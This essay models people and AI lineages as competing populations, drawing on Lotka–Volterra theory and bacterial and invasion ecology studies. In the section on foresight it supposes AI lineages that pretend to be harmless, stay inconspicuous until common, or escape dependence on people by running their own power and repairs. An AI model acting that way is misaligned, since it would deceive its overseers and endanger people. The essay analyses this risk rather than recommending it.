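In 1975 May and Warren Leonard analysed the simplest case of competitors that cycle instead of settling, in which three species displace one another in a circle. In an example with equal carrying capacities and growth rates of 1, each species has an effect of 1.5 on the species it displaces and 0.6 on the species that displaces it. If these two coefficients added up to less than 2, the three species would settle at equal abundances. They add up to 2.1, so this equilibrium is unstable, and each species in turn comes close to complete dominance.

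While species 1 dominates, species 2 grows at a rate of 0.4 and species 3 shrinks at a rate of 0.5. Because the decline is faster than the growth, each period of dominance lasts about 1.25 times as long as the one before, and each low point is deeper. With a carrying capacity of one million and a first low point of 10,000, the next five are roughly 3,200, 750, 120, 13 and 0.8. The cycle continues forever in the equations, but in a real community one species would die out around the last of these low points, and one of the remaining two would then displace the other.

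Large random communities can also fluctuate persistently. Zenari, Ferraro and colleagues (2025) simulated 400 species in *Generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with quenched random interactions and saturating nonlinear response*. In their model, species' effects on one another level off at high abundance, which prevents the unlimited growth that highly variable interaction coefficients can otherwise cause. When the coefficients varied by more than a critical amount, the community could fluctuate chaotically or much more mildly, depending on the correlation between the two species' effects in each pair.

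In these simulations, constant immigration of 10⁻⁸ of each species' carrying capacity per unit of time keeps the fluctuations going. Without it, species come so close to extinction that the dynamics become slower and slower. With it, a species that its competitors cause to shrink at a rate of 0.5 levels off at about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its carrying capacity and grows again when those competitors decline. Without immigration, the same species would fall from its carrying capacity to about 10⁻¹¹ of it in 50 units of time. The equations could still let it recover from there, even though this would be less than one individual for a species with a carrying capacity of eight billion.

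People have no outside population to replenish them, so their survival would depend on the lowest number they reached and on luck at each low point. In a simple model of random births and deaths, if births are 10% more frequent than deaths, a population of 50 has a less than 1% chance of dying out, but a population of 10 has a 39% chance. Bad years and inbreeding would increase both figures. The risk also accumulates, so with a 5% risk at each low point, the chance of surviving ten of them is 60%. AI lineages are more like the simulated species in this respect, because a developer can redeploy a retired model from stored files.

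### Winning every pairwise contest and losing the mixture

A species that outcompetes each of its rivals separately can still lose to them together. Suppose that all carrying capacities are 100 and that species 1 has a competitive effect of 1.2 on each of two rivals, while each rival has an effect of 0.9 on species 1. Species 1 then displaces either rival alone, whatever their starting abundances. But if the rivals have an effect of only 0.2 on each other, they can coexist at about 83 each, and their combined effect on species 1 is then 150, more than its carrying capacity. When all three start at equal abundances, species 1 dies out. It wins only if it starts more than three times as abundant as each rival.

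In this example the coefficients stay the same in the mixture. Manhart and Shakhnovich (2018), in *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource*, found a case in which the outcome of competition between two strains reverses when a third is present. Their simulated microbes compete for one resource, which is renewed each time it runs out. The strains differ in how long they wait before growing, how fast they grow, and how many cells they produce per unit of resource.

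The strain that won every pairwise contest began growing early but grew slowly and used the resource wastefully. Against one rival, it used up the resource before the rival's faster growth could make up for a later start. The two rivals together used the resource more efficiently, so the growth phase lasted longer and their faster growth mattered more. The pairwise winner then died out, unless it started at a high enough share of the population. In the same model, strains that coexist in pairs generally do not all coexist, and three strains do not coexist if the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

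### Self-organization under pruning

Thomsen, Dubbeldam and Hanel (2026), in *Gardner volumes and self-organization in a minimal model of complex ecosystems*, studied what happens when extinct species can return. In their model, each species' abundance changes at a rate set by the summed effects of the other species and a death rate that is the same for all species. A species becomes extinct when its abundance reaches zero and returns as soon as the summed effects of the active species on it are positive. Each extinction or return changes which part of the interaction matrix is active.

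In simulations of 5,000 species, the active share did not typically fall below one half. Each active species must have a positive abundance, and the effects on each extinct species must add up to a negative number, so there is one condition per species. Random conditions of this kind can usually all hold only if there are fewer than two for each active species, so more than half of all species must usually be active. When Thomsen and colleagues made extinction permanent, the active share could fall below half.

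If the effects that two species have on each other are positively correlated, the extinctions and returns eventually stop. The remaining species then all have positive abundances and grow in fixed proportions, which a random selection of species would be very unlikely to do. If the effects are strongly opposed, as between predators and prey, the extinctions and returns never stop. In both cases, only a tiny share of the possible compositions prevents extinct species from returning, so even a small disturbance can bring one back and start a new round of changes.

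Assembly in this model therefore produces order that is easily disrupted. This may not apply to Lotka–Volterra communities, because they have a single, globally stable equilibrium when they are well below May's limit.

### Random, fixed coefficients

Miller and colleagues obtained similar results with other distributions, carrying capacities, growth rates and rates of arrival, so the general pattern does not depend on one set of numbers. But specific figures, such as the one-in-five chance of entry, depend on the assumed distribution. They would apply to people and AI only if the coefficients for people and AI came from a similar distribution.

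Independent random draws also let the effects of different rivals average out. AI lineages that use the same chips, energy and training methods would probably affect people in similar ways, so if one were harmful, most might be. The load on people would be much higher than a simulation with independent coefficients would suggest if most lineages were harmful, and much lower if most were harmless.

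The simulated invaders usually resemble the residents statistically. A new AI lineage could be better adapted than any resident, since developers select for success. If each of the three survivors described above affected a newcomer with a coefficient of 0.7, their combined effect would be only 81% of its carrying capacity, so it could always enter.

Fixed coefficients also make failure permanent, which it may not be for AI. In the simulation by Miller and colleagues, an excluded species tries again about every 20 generations with the same coefficients, so it fails each time against a settled community. A developer can change a failed lineage before its next attempt, and people and the established lineages can adapt as well. A community that no member of a fixed pool can enter may therefore still be open to a later version of one of those members.

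## Experiments with bacterial communities

Experimenters cannot draw the competition coefficients of real bacteria at random, as modellers do in simulations, but they can control the two quantities on which the theory depends, the number of species and the strength of their interactions. They set the number by choosing how many strains to mix, and they strengthen the interactions by adding food. Extra food produces larger populations, which change their surroundings more. For example, bacteria turn glucose into acids and urea into ammonia, so a well-fed population can make the liquid too acidic or too alkaline for its neighbours.

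Bacteria multiply within hours and fit into small wells on a plastic plate, so ecologists can make fifty copies of a community and leave one species out of half of them, which they cannot do with a forest. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion* (2025), the physicist Jeff Gore and his colleagues can set up controls and replicates relatively easily, and they count the species by sequencing the DNA in each well.

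### From coexistence to fluctuation

In 2022 Jiliang Hu, Gore and colleagues at MIT used this approach to test the predictions for large communities. MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* describes how they built communities of 2 to 48 species and grew them with different amounts of food. With few species and weak interactions, every species persisted. When they increased the number of species or the strength of the interactions, some species died out and the rest settled at steady abundances. With further increases, the abundances fluctuated persistently.

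The theory predicts this order, because a growing community loses its feasible equilibrium before it loses stability. The formulas for large random communities give rough estimates of the thresholds. If the competition coefficients are spread evenly between zero and twice their average, as Hu and colleagues assume in their simulations, a community of 20 species should have its first extinctions at an average coefficient of about 0.14 and start to fluctuate persistently at about 0.35. With 48 species, the thresholds are about 0.08 and 0.26.

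Gore points out that his group made its predictions without knowing which species helped or harmed which. But adding food is an imprecise way to strengthen interactions. It probably raises both the average interaction coefficient and the variation among coefficients, which have different effects in the theory, and it raises the carrying capacities too. The experiments therefore support the order of the phases better than they support the formulas for where each one begins.

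The variety of resources matters as well as the amount. In *Increased nutrient diversity can induce loss of microbial diversity*, researchers grew every pair of 14 strains for five days on 1, 8 or 16 different resources. With more resources, competition increased and fewer pairs coexisted, even though a wider choice should give two strains more ways to avoid competing. The researchers attribute both changes to greater uptake of resources.

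### What lets a newcomer in

Hu and colleagues then tested invasions in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*. From a library of 80 strains, collected from soil, tree leaves and the Charles River, they drew 17 sets of 20 and grew each set with plenty of food. Every day they diluted each community 30-fold into fresh medium and added a trace of all 20 original species to imitate migration. On day 6 they added a small amount of one invader from outside the set, testing seven to nine invaders separately for each community. They counted an invasion as successful if the invader made up more than 0.08% of the community on day 12.

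Only 9 of 121 invasions succeeded. Eight of the 17 communities were already fluctuating when the invaders arrived. Invaders established themselves in 8 of 61 attempts in these communities, compared with 1 of 60 in the stable ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that fluctuations create temporary openings. The food supply and acidity keep changing in a fluctuating community, whereas a stable community with no room for a newcomer one day has none the next. The ratio of the two success rates is uncertain because there were only nine successes and up to nine attempts shared the same set of residents.

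Weaker interactions made invasion much easier, and so did a smaller species pool:

| Food | Species in the pool | Successful invasions |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce (weak interactions) | 12 | 85% |
| Scarce (weak interactions) | 20 | 56% |
| Plentiful (strong interactions) | 20 | 7% |

The best single predictor of an invader's survival was the share of the original species that had survived until it arrived. An invader that statistically resembles the original species should have about the same chance of surviving as they did. But with plentiful food, only 7% of invaders survived, compared with between 10% and 45% of the original 20 species in each community. Species that arrive early can become abundant and suppress a latecomer that would have survived if it had been there from the start. In the simulations, this happened in communities that had several alternative stable states or cycled regularly,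 but not to any significant degree in communities that fluctuated chaotically, because chaotic motion gradually erases the effect of the starting abundances.

Other experimenters have directly measured the advantage of the established population. In *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, researchers took the four species that could each dominate a six-species community and grew them in pairs. They started each pair twice, with a different species making up 99% of the cells each time. In all six pairs, the species that started in the majority excluded the other, usually within one or two cycles of growth and dilution.

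A newcomer can overcome this advantage by arriving in large enough numbers. Ye, Shalev and Ratzke (2025), in *Biotic resistance predictably shifts microbial invasion regimes*, filled the first four wells of a row with an invader and the next eight with residents, then moved a fixed fraction of each well into its neighbours every day for ten days. The invader advanced steadily when the residents resisted weakly. When they resisted more strongly, it advanced in bursts, with pauses while its numbers built up at the front. When resistance was strong and the daily transfers were small, it stopped, although more invaders kept arriving. The same three patterns occurred with a single resident species and with several resident communities of worm gut bacteria.

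To predict which pattern would occur, Ye and colleagues mixed the invader and the residents in different proportions and measured the invader's share a day later. When the residents reduce a small share of invaders but not a large one, the invader advances only if its arrival rate exceeds a critical level.

An invader's growth rate on its own was a poor guide to its success. The fastest-growing invader that Hu and colleagues tested, a *Bacillus*, established itself in 2 of 37 attempts, whereas a *Pseudomonas* with ordinary growth did so in 16 of 35. In *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2018) studied how invaders and residents affected each other. They added three invaders to test tubes that held one or two of eight species from a pond in Atlanta. For each invader–resident pair, they measured the fraction by which each species' growth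 fell when the other was already established. If the invader's growth falls by 40% and the resident's by 90%, the niche difference, which measures how far the two avoid competing, is 1 − √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.4, and the invader's competitive advantage is √(0.9/0.4) = 1.5.

Niche difference best explained how well an invader did, and competitive advantage best explained how much it changed the resident populations. An invader whose niche differs from the residents' may therefore enter easily and change them little, while one with a similar niche and a competitive advantage is more likely to displace them.

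If people are the established population and AI lineages are the newcomers, the advantage of arriving first is only partly reassuring. That advantage was greatest where interactions were strong, but successful invaders also changed the list of surviving species more there, by 53% compared with 39% where food was scarce. The invaders in these experiments started in small numbers, but new AI lineages might not.

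### Pairs and mixtures

In the worked example with two lineages, people survived alongside a lineage that would have eliminated them had the two been alone, because a second lineage held it back. Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, found that bacteria often depend on the other species present in a similar way. They separated the members of 12 stably coexisting communities and grew them in pairs under the same conditions. The communities had 3 to 10 species each, according to *Microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, an account from CNB-CSIC, the Spanish research centre of the study's lead author, Álvaro Sánchez. In most pairs, one species excluded the other.

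Chang and colleagues found a strong competitive hierarchy. The species that won in pairs also tended to be the most abundant in the whole community. Rock-paper-scissors competition therefore did not explain how the species that lost in pairs survived there.

In *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026) asked whether ordinary Lotka–Volterra competition could explain why species that cannot coexist as a pair sometimes coexist in a larger community. They simulated pools of 80 species with random pairwise effects and no higher-order interactions. When the effects were mostly competitive and varied enough, most of the stable communities that formed contained at least one pair that could not coexist alone. In communities of ten species, such pairs could make up to about 60% of all pairs, close to the 60–70% found in some experiments.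 The maximum share was lower in larger communities.

Stable communities that contain excluding pairs need asymmetry between species. If any two species affected each other equally and had equal carrying capacities, a stable community would need every coefficient between members to be below 1, so any two members could coexist as a pair. With unequal effects, a species that loses to a rival in a pair can survive in the community because other species suppress that rival. In the simulated communities with excluding pairs, about half of the net effects between species were positive, even though most direct effects were harmful.

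The net effect of one species on another includes indirect effects that pass through chains of other species. Longer chains contribute less and less when interactions are weak, but they contribute more than short ones when interactions are strong enough. In that case, the net effect can hardly be predicted from the direct effect. This happens roughly when the average interaction coefficient multiplied by the number of other species exceeds 1. For ten species, an average just over 0.11 is enough.

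Small errors in measuring the coefficients make prediction even harder. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi estimate that with errors of about 10%, only half of the species sets predicted to coexist would do so in a moderately sensitive community, and only 15% in a more sensitive one.

The simulations match Chang and colleagues' results in the number of excluding pairs but not in their arrangement. If species affect one another at random, about a quarter of all sets of three mutually excluding species should form a rock-paper-scissors loop, compared with at most 0.3% in the experiments. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi could lower the share by adding a hierarchy. In one version, the species compete for a single food with different efficiencies and also live on one another's waste, but no data supported its parameter values. Their analysis therefore shows that pairwise effects are enough for this kind of coexistence,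 but the cause in the real communities remains open. The abstract of *Multispecies Coexistence Emerges From Pairwise Exclusions in Communities With Competitive Hierarchy* also mentions help between species and higher-order interactions as possible causes.

Experiments on pairs can be a good guide in other communities. Granada Agudelo, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness*, studied nine strains of rhizobia, bacteria that live in nodules on the roots of legumes and supply the plant with nitrogen. They put all 36 pairs on seedlings of *Mimosa pudica* and measured the bacteria in the nodules 28 days later. In 15 pairs, one strain fell below the detection limit. In 14 others, both strains persisted but at least one was more or less abundant than expected. The winners and losers formed a ranking without loops.

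Granada Agudelo and colleagues then put six or eight strains on the same seedlings. The strains' ranking in pairs closely matched their ranking in the mixtures, with correlations of 0.94 for six strains and 0.93 for eight. The two strains that ranked highest in pairs made up at least 95% of the eight-strain mixture in four of six experiments, and 72% and 85% in the other two.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found a hierarchy, and in both the winners of pairwise contests tended to be the most common in the mixture. In Chang and colleagues' communities, the pairwise results did not predict whether the weaker species would survive. Granada Agudelo and colleagues compared rankings rather than which strains survived, and most of their weaker strains also remained detectable in the eight-strain mixture.

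The choice of species may explain part of the remaining difference. Chang and colleagues started with species that already coexisted, so any pair that could not coexist alone must have done so because of the rest of the community. The rhizobia came from several countries and host plants and had not been selected for compatibility. They also grew for only one 28-day period, which may be too short for a weak strain to disappear.

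Rhizobia may also have fewer ways to affect each other indirectly than bacteria that share one liquid. Usually a single bacterium founds a nodule and its descendants fill it, so the strains mainly compete to get in. Differences in their ability to do so probably explain at least 20 of the 29 interactions that Granada Agudelo and colleagues detected, and effects between strains after infection were rarer and generally weaker. In a shared liquid, all the bacteria are exposed to the same acidity and can feed on one another's waste, so a third species can easily change the outcome between two others. Pairwise comparisons of people with each AI lineage would similarly be most useful if the lineages had little effect on one another.

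### Two competitors with a shared partner

Competitors can also coexist because they depend on the same partner. Hammarlund, Gedeon and colleagues (2021), in *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners*, built a community from two strains of *E. coli* and one of *Salmonella*. Both *E. coli* strains feed on lactose and release acetate. One cannot make the amino acid methionine and the other cannot make arginine, so each must get the one it lacks from its surroundings to grow. The *Salmonella* strain, which cannot use lactose, lives on the acetate and releases both amino acids.

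When Hammarlund and colleagues supplied the amino acids directly, the arginine-dependent strain outcompeted the methionine-dependent strain from every starting share, although it grew only about 2% faster. When the amino acids came only from *Salmonella*, the methionine-dependent strain rose from 0.6% of the *E. coli* to about 50% in one growth cycle. When it started at 98.5%, it fell to about 78%. Each strain could increase when rare, so the two could coexist.

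The *Salmonella* grows about a quarter as fast as the *E. coli*, so amino acids are scarce at first. The common strain uses up its amino acid and has to wait for more. The rare strain needs so little of its amino acid that it never runs short, so it grows at full speed and takes a larger share of the lactose. Lactose still limits the total amount of *E. coli*.

In a model of the same community, the strains stopped coexisting when the partner grew almost as fast as they did, because neither amino acid was then scarce. When both strains needed the same amino acid, the faster-growing one displaced the other even if the partner grew slowly. A third strain could coexist with the other two if it needed a third amino acid.

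AI lineages are partly similar to the *E. coli* strains. They compete for chips and energy as the strains compete for lactose, and all currently depend on people, who build data centres more slowly than a lineage can copy itself. The model suggests that this dependence would preserve several lineages only if each needed something different from people, such as customers in a separate market. If they all needed the same power stations and technicians, the fastest-growing lineage would still displace the others.

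The *Salmonella* in the experiment needs the acetate, however, whereas people can live without AI. The *E. coli* release acetate as a by-product of feeding, so they cannot keep growing without supplying their partner, but an AI lineage might be able to stop serving people and still compete. The final amount of *Salmonella* was similar whatever the mixture of *E. coli* strains, so the experiment gives no sign that the partner gains or loses from having two competing suppliers instead of one.

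The dependence also did not last, because *E. coli* evolved the ability to make the missing amino acids during repeated transfers. This prevented Hammarlund and colleagues from tracking the strains over the long term. An AI lineage that could run its own power supply and repairs would have escaped its dependence in a similar way.

### Time, space and foresight

These experiments lasted days or weeks. A community diluted 30-fold each day must double about five times to recover, so the invasion experiment of Hu and colleagues covered about 60 doublings. That is long enough for many populations to settle, but they judged a community's stability by its total biomass over only three days, which could miss slow changes.

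Sixty doublings also leave little time for evolution. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* tested competitors against yeast and *E. coli* from the start of a long experiment in which the two grew together, and against their descendants after 1,000 and 4,000 generations. Evolution in one of the two species made the pair harder to invade. A newcomer's success or failure in a 12-day test might therefore change if the residents had more time to evolve.

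The volumes are also small, at 0.2 millilitres per well in the *Salmonella* experiment and 6 millilitres per tube in Li and colleagues' experiment. Experimenters usually shake the containers, so the contents mix and a weak species has nowhere to grow away from its competitors. Hu and colleagues, however, added a trace of every original species each day, which could bring back a species that had disappeared. Their fluctuating communities kept about twice as many species as the stable ones, but might have kept fewer without these additions.

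Some bacteria release toxins against competitors, but bacteria do not act strategically. They cannot recognize that a rare newcomer will be dangerous in ten days, agree with one rival to act against another, or pretend to be harmless until they are common. People can do these things, and AI lineages might. Foresight would matter most in cases like the six pairs in which the majority always won. People could restrict a lineage while it is still rare, when their advantage is greatest, but a lineage that anticipated this could stay inconspicuous until it was common.

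## Observations of natural communities and multiple invasions

Natural communities have had more time and space than communities in shaken test tubes, but ecologists cannot add species to a lake at will, so they mostly compare existing communities. Under May's condition, σ√(SC) < 1, communities with a higher σ√(SC) should recover less well from disturbances. If unstable communities disappear, the remaining ones should also show a trade-off, with fewer or weaker interactions where there are more species. The largest test of the first prediction found almost no support for it, while a test of the second found the trade-off.

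### Food webs

*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz et al., 2016) compares 116 marine, freshwater and terrestrial food webs. The webs came from Ecopath, a modelling tool that fisheries scientists use to balance what each group of organisms produces against what predators and fishers remove. Each model lists the biomass, production, consumption and diet of 6 to 54 groups. A group can be a single fish species or all the plankton.

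Jacquet and colleagues calculated the interactions from these feeding data. Suppose a predator has a biomass of 1 tonne per square kilometre and eats four times its own weight a year, and half of its food is a prey with a biomass of 10 tonnes. Each extra tonne of predator then removes 2 tonnes of that prey a year. An extra tonne of prey increases the prey's biomass by a tenth, so the predator eats 0.2 tonnes more a year. If it turns a tenth of its food into growth, it gains 0.02 tonnes a year. The effects of −2 and +0.02 are one pair of entries in the community matrix. The calculation assumes that the web is at equilibrium and that a predator's intake rises in proportion to its prey.

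Ecopath contains no data on how strongly each group limits itself, so Jacquet and colleagues set self-damping to zero and calculated how much each web would need to be stable. This amount was unrelated to the number of groups or the connectance, and May's combined measure, σ√(SC), explained only 4% of its variation.

They then scrambled the matrices to find out which feature of real webs hides May's pattern. Each scrambled web had the same number of groups, connectance and σ as the original. The slope in the table is the extra self-damping needed for each unit of σ√(SC).

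| Matrices | Slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Real food webs | 0.005 | 4% |
| Predator and prey effects no longer matched in size | 0.06 | 20% |
| Effects redrawn from a normal distribution | 0.24 | 65% |
| All structure removed | 0.33 | 66% |

May's pattern returned most strongly when Jacquet and colleagues replaced the real distribution of effects, which has many weak effects and a few strong ones. Allesina and Tang had calculated that such a distribution makes large predator–prey communities less stable. Jacquet and colleagues think their result differs because their webs are small. In a web of a few dozen groups, a cluster of two to five strongly linked species can dominate the system, and the theory of very large matrices doesn't describe this well.

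The result held when they varied the biomass, consumption and production figures by about 10%, and when they used only the 37 webs with the most detailed groups. They could not rule out that species in complex webs limit their own growth more strongly, which would also affect how stability varies with complexity.

The same webs do show a trade-off, in that effects between groups varied less in webs with more links per group (rank correlation −0.64). But the method would produce some of this trade-off even if stability played no part. The shares of a predator's diet must add up to 100%, so a predator with ten kinds of prey has weaker links on average than one with two.

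### Bacteria in people and sponges

Yonatan, Amit and colleagues (2022) looked for the trade-off between complexity and stability in bacteria, using DNA surveys of the human body and of sea sponges (*Complexity–stability trade-off in empirical microbial ecosystems*). They treated each part of the body and each region where sponges grow as a separate ecosystem. The communities had tens to hundreds of species, according to *Top-down analysis of the complexity of environmental and human-associated microbial ecosystems* (Yonatan, Amit and Bashan).

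A thousand species have almost a million possible effects on one another, and a typical survey has only dozens of samples, too few to estimate each effect. In *Human and sponge microbial communities exhibit a stability-complexity tradeoff*, Amit and colleagues instead compared the bacteria of two people at a time, measuring how many species they shared and how much the proportions of the shared species differed. If species do not affect one another, the shared species should have similar proportions however many other species differ. If they do interact, a few extra species in one person change the proportions of the rest, so pairs of people with more species in common should also have more similar proportions. The group used the steepness of this relationship as a measure of "effective connectance", and it matched the true value well in simulated communities with random interactions.

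Communities with many species had low effective connectance in people, in sponges and in the two combined. Communities with few species could have high or low values. One would expect this if May's condition set an upper limit, because a small community can be well below that limit.

One weakness of the method is that it assumes two species affect each other in the same way in every host. Differences between hosts could also look like interactions, since two people with similar diets might have similar species in similar proportions. And effective connectance does not distinguish a community with few interactions from one with many weak ones.

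The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. If unstable communities disappear, the remaining ones could be about equally stable, and complexity would then be a poor predictor of stability. Both found the trade-off that this explanation requires. The studies also cover different interactions. Food webs consist of predator–prey pairs, whose opposite effects on each other favour stability, whereas bacteria also compete for food and change each other's surroundings. AI lineages that compete for chips and customers would resemble the bacteria more closely. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* notes that earlier food-web studies found both positive and negative relationships between the number of groups and stability.

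### Sublinear growth and its critics

In *Diversity begets stability* (2024), Hatton, Mazzarisi and colleagues propose that May's pattern is absent because populations do not grow as the Lotka–Volterra equations assume. In their model, a population's production scales with its biomass raised to a power below 1. Mazzarisi and Smerlak analysed the "anti-May" behaviour that this kind of growth law produces. Data on biomass and productivity suggest an exponent of about 3/4, so a population 16 times as large produces only 8 times as much. Under this growth law, competitors do not exclude one another, and communities with more species are more stable. In McGill University's *Species diversity promotes ecosystem stability*, Hatton warns that losing species could therefore destabilize an ecosystem further and prevent its recovery.

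Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking sublinear growth*, object that the coexistence comes from an unrealistic feature of the model. With an exponent of 3/4, production per head doubles when a population falls to a sixteenth of its size, and it rises without limit as the population approaches zero, so no competitor can eliminate the population. If the same rule applied to people, a fall from eight billion to 800,000 would raise births per head tenfold, to roughly three times the highest national birth rates on record.

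Aguadé-Gorgorió and colleagues simulated the model with random competition and removed any species that fell below two individuals. Larger communities then lost species, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The surviving communities were still more likely to be stable when they started with more species, so this part of Hatton's result held. But large communities rarely became stable without losing species.

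A second objection is that errors in population counts can create an apparent sublinear pattern where none exists. Ecologists usually estimate density dependence, the effect of a population's size on its growth per head, from repeated counts. If one count is too low by chance, the population looks small and its growth until the next count looks fast. Most models of competition for specific resources also do not produce sublinear growth, as Letten (2024) points out in *We need to talk about (sublinear) density dependence*.

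Orr, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Growth-density inversion in Escherichia coli reveals superlinear, not sublinear, density dependence*, avoided the counting problem by fixing the growth rate and measuring the density. They kept *E. coli* in 30-millilitre tanks from which liquid drained at a constant rate while fresh medium flowed in, so a steady population had to grow exactly as fast as the outflow removed it. They fitted the results with a version of the logistic equation in which growth per head is r(1 − (N/K)^θ). The ordinary logistic equation has θ = 1, and sublinear density dependence has θ below 1. They estimated θ at 4.55 (95% range 2.32 to 8.38). At half its carrying capacity, such a population still has 96% of its maximum growth per head, compared with 50% in the ordinary equation, so it would gain very little extra growth if competitors reduced it further.

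This is one species in a tank with one limiting food, so it does not refute sublinear growth in forests or fish. Orr and colleagues also report that Mazzarisi and others found sublinear growth in *E. coli* at intermediate densities. They suspect this pattern appears when bacteria exhaust one resource and switch to another.

A sublinear pattern could also emerge in a large region even if no local population grows that way. Al-Hiyasat, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities*, simulated Lotka–Volterra competitors in many patches linked by migration, with growth rates that fluctuated independently in each patch. Most species died out with migration or fluctuations alone, but all of them persisted with both if the fluctuations were strong enough, although the average competition coefficient was 2 in some simulations.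 At any moment, different species did well in different patches, and migrants from good patches kept the species alive in bad ones. When migration was slow, growth-rate fluctuations of about 10% were enough. Sixteen patches could support roughly a hundred species.

New arrivals in this model succeeded and barely disturbed the residents, which would be good news for a population facing many newcomers. But faster migration makes the patches more alike and means that coexistence requires larger fluctuations. If developers released AI lineages everywhere at once, and those lineages succeeded or failed everywhere together, people would have fewer places to recover.

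### Native species under several invaders

Native species that face several invaders at once are the closest natural parallel to people among many AI lineages. Ecologists compare the combined harm with what they would expect from each invader's separate effect, and the expectation depends on how they combine those effects. If natives weigh 100 grams without invaders, 70 with the first invader alone and 60 with the second alone, subtracting both losses predicts 30 grams with both invaders. Multiplying the remaining shares, 0.7 × 0.6, predicts 42 grams. If the actual weight is 36 grams, the combined harm is smaller than the first method predicts and larger than the second predicts.

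The worked example with identical lineages shows another problem. With a competition coefficient of 0.5 between lineages, one lineage left 43 people out of 100, and two left 22. Multiplying the surviving shares gives an expected 18, so two lineages do less harm than expected, as do three and four. But the fifth lineage eliminates people, whereas multiplying the shares would leave about one in a hundred. A study of two or three invaders could therefore find less harm than expected and give no warning of an extinction threshold.

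*Invasive plant richness and abundance synergistically amplify co-invasion success* reports that, in experimental mixtures of two or three invasive plants, the number of invasive species and their abundance reinforce each other. It presents this as evidence of "invasional meltdown", in which invaders make one another more successful. In a well-known example from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, introduced ants protect introduced scale insects, which feed the ants honeydew, and the resulting huge ant colonies have killed millions of native red crabs.

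The plant experiment measures how invaders affect one another by comparing the biomass of a mixture with an expected value. For each species, the expected value is its biomass when grown alone times its initial share of the mixture. A higher biomass counts as a positive interaction, but it can mean either that the invaders help one another or that they use different resources. Two of the identical lineages would count as interacting positively, because each harms itself more than it harms the other. The distinction may matter little for natives, because the load on them rises in either case.

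*Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common* combines published experiments with field surveys and finds that invaders often do not affect one another. Such invaders do not help one another, but they also do not hold one another back. In the worked calculation, the competitive load on people was highest in this case. A "neutral" result can also mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect.

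*Impacts of Single and Multiple Co‐Existing Invasive Species* compares the effects of one and two invaders on native ant communities in the subtropics. Its formula adds the separate effects of the two invaders, each in proportion to how heavily it has invaded, and a joint term for the two together. If a site would have 20 native species without invaders, and one invader alone would remove 6 and the other 5, the separate effects predict that 9 remain with both. The joint term is negative if fewer than 9 remain and positive if more do. Like the plant experiment, this approach covers only a few invaders at a time.

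The evidence for vertebrates is thin. *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time* started from 403 articles and found only eight studies that included both a treatment with two invasive vertebrates and one with one of them removed. These studies provided 128 observations, 16 per study on average, so the observations are not 128 independent tests. The analysis was prompted by concern that removing a single invader can have unexpected effects on native species. As with lineages A and B in the worked calculation, the removed invader may have been holding back a more harmful one.

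These studies do not support a general rule that several invaders together do more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Invaders sometimes help one another, but often they seem to have no effect on one another. Comparing two invaders with one also can't show whether a tenth would matter.

### What the survivors cannot show

Field ecologists see only communities that have lasted long enough to be studied. Species that survive assembly tend to compete less strongly with one another than species in the whole pool do, as in the simulations by Miller and colleagues. An observer who arrived after assembly would therefore underestimate how strongly a typical newcomer competes.

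The same gap biases studies of invaders in opposite directions. Native species that died out under the first invader are gone when the second arrives, so the remaining natives look hardier than the original community was. Invaders that failed often leave no record, so the known invaders look more dangerous than newcomers generally are. Observations of current communities cannot show how large either error is.

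Data on interaction strengths are also lacking. Jacquet and colleagues inferred them from diets, and Yonatan and colleagues replaced them with a single measure for the whole community. Even a population's effect on itself is hard to estimate, though it requires no information about other species. According to *Weak signals, strong debates* (2024), statistical methods tend to overestimate this effect in short series of counts. The same paper cites Gebreyohannes and Houlahan's analysis of 16,000 series, in which including density dependence did not significantly improve predictions. Estimating how each of a hundred competitors affects one species would be far harder.

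Akjouj and colleagues add that a community may be less diverse than it appears because few of its species live in any one place. A regional list of 500 species would then greatly overstate the S in May's condition.

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing species by planting natives and invaders together from the start, and they can choose the number of invaders. But a plant that loses half its biomass in one season may take decades to disappear, or may never disappear, so a short experiment measures harm more reliably than extinction.

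## What is known about AI lineages as competing populations

Nobody can run planting experiments of this kind with people and AI lineages, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of a competition coefficient for any AI lineage. But researchers have measured quantities close to some of those in the Lotka–Volterra model, such as how many lineages exist, how alike they are and how quickly one AI model replaces another. Most of this work covers open models, which developers publish for anyone to copy, or the market in which companies buy access to models.

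### Descent and the number of lineages

Developers of open models usually adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and many record which one they used. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct descendants have descendants of their own. Some other trees are almost 40 generations deep.

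Models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, which indicates inheritance. But two models adapted from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because each model would change in its own way. So developers must be changing models in similar directions. About 15% of adapted models have a different licence from their parent, and most of these changes are towards more permissive licences.

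Laufer and colleagues compared the labels and descriptions that developers attach to models, not the models' behaviour, so the study does not show whether models also inherit effects on people. The trees also omit unrecorded relationships, so two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 count as separate families although one company released both.

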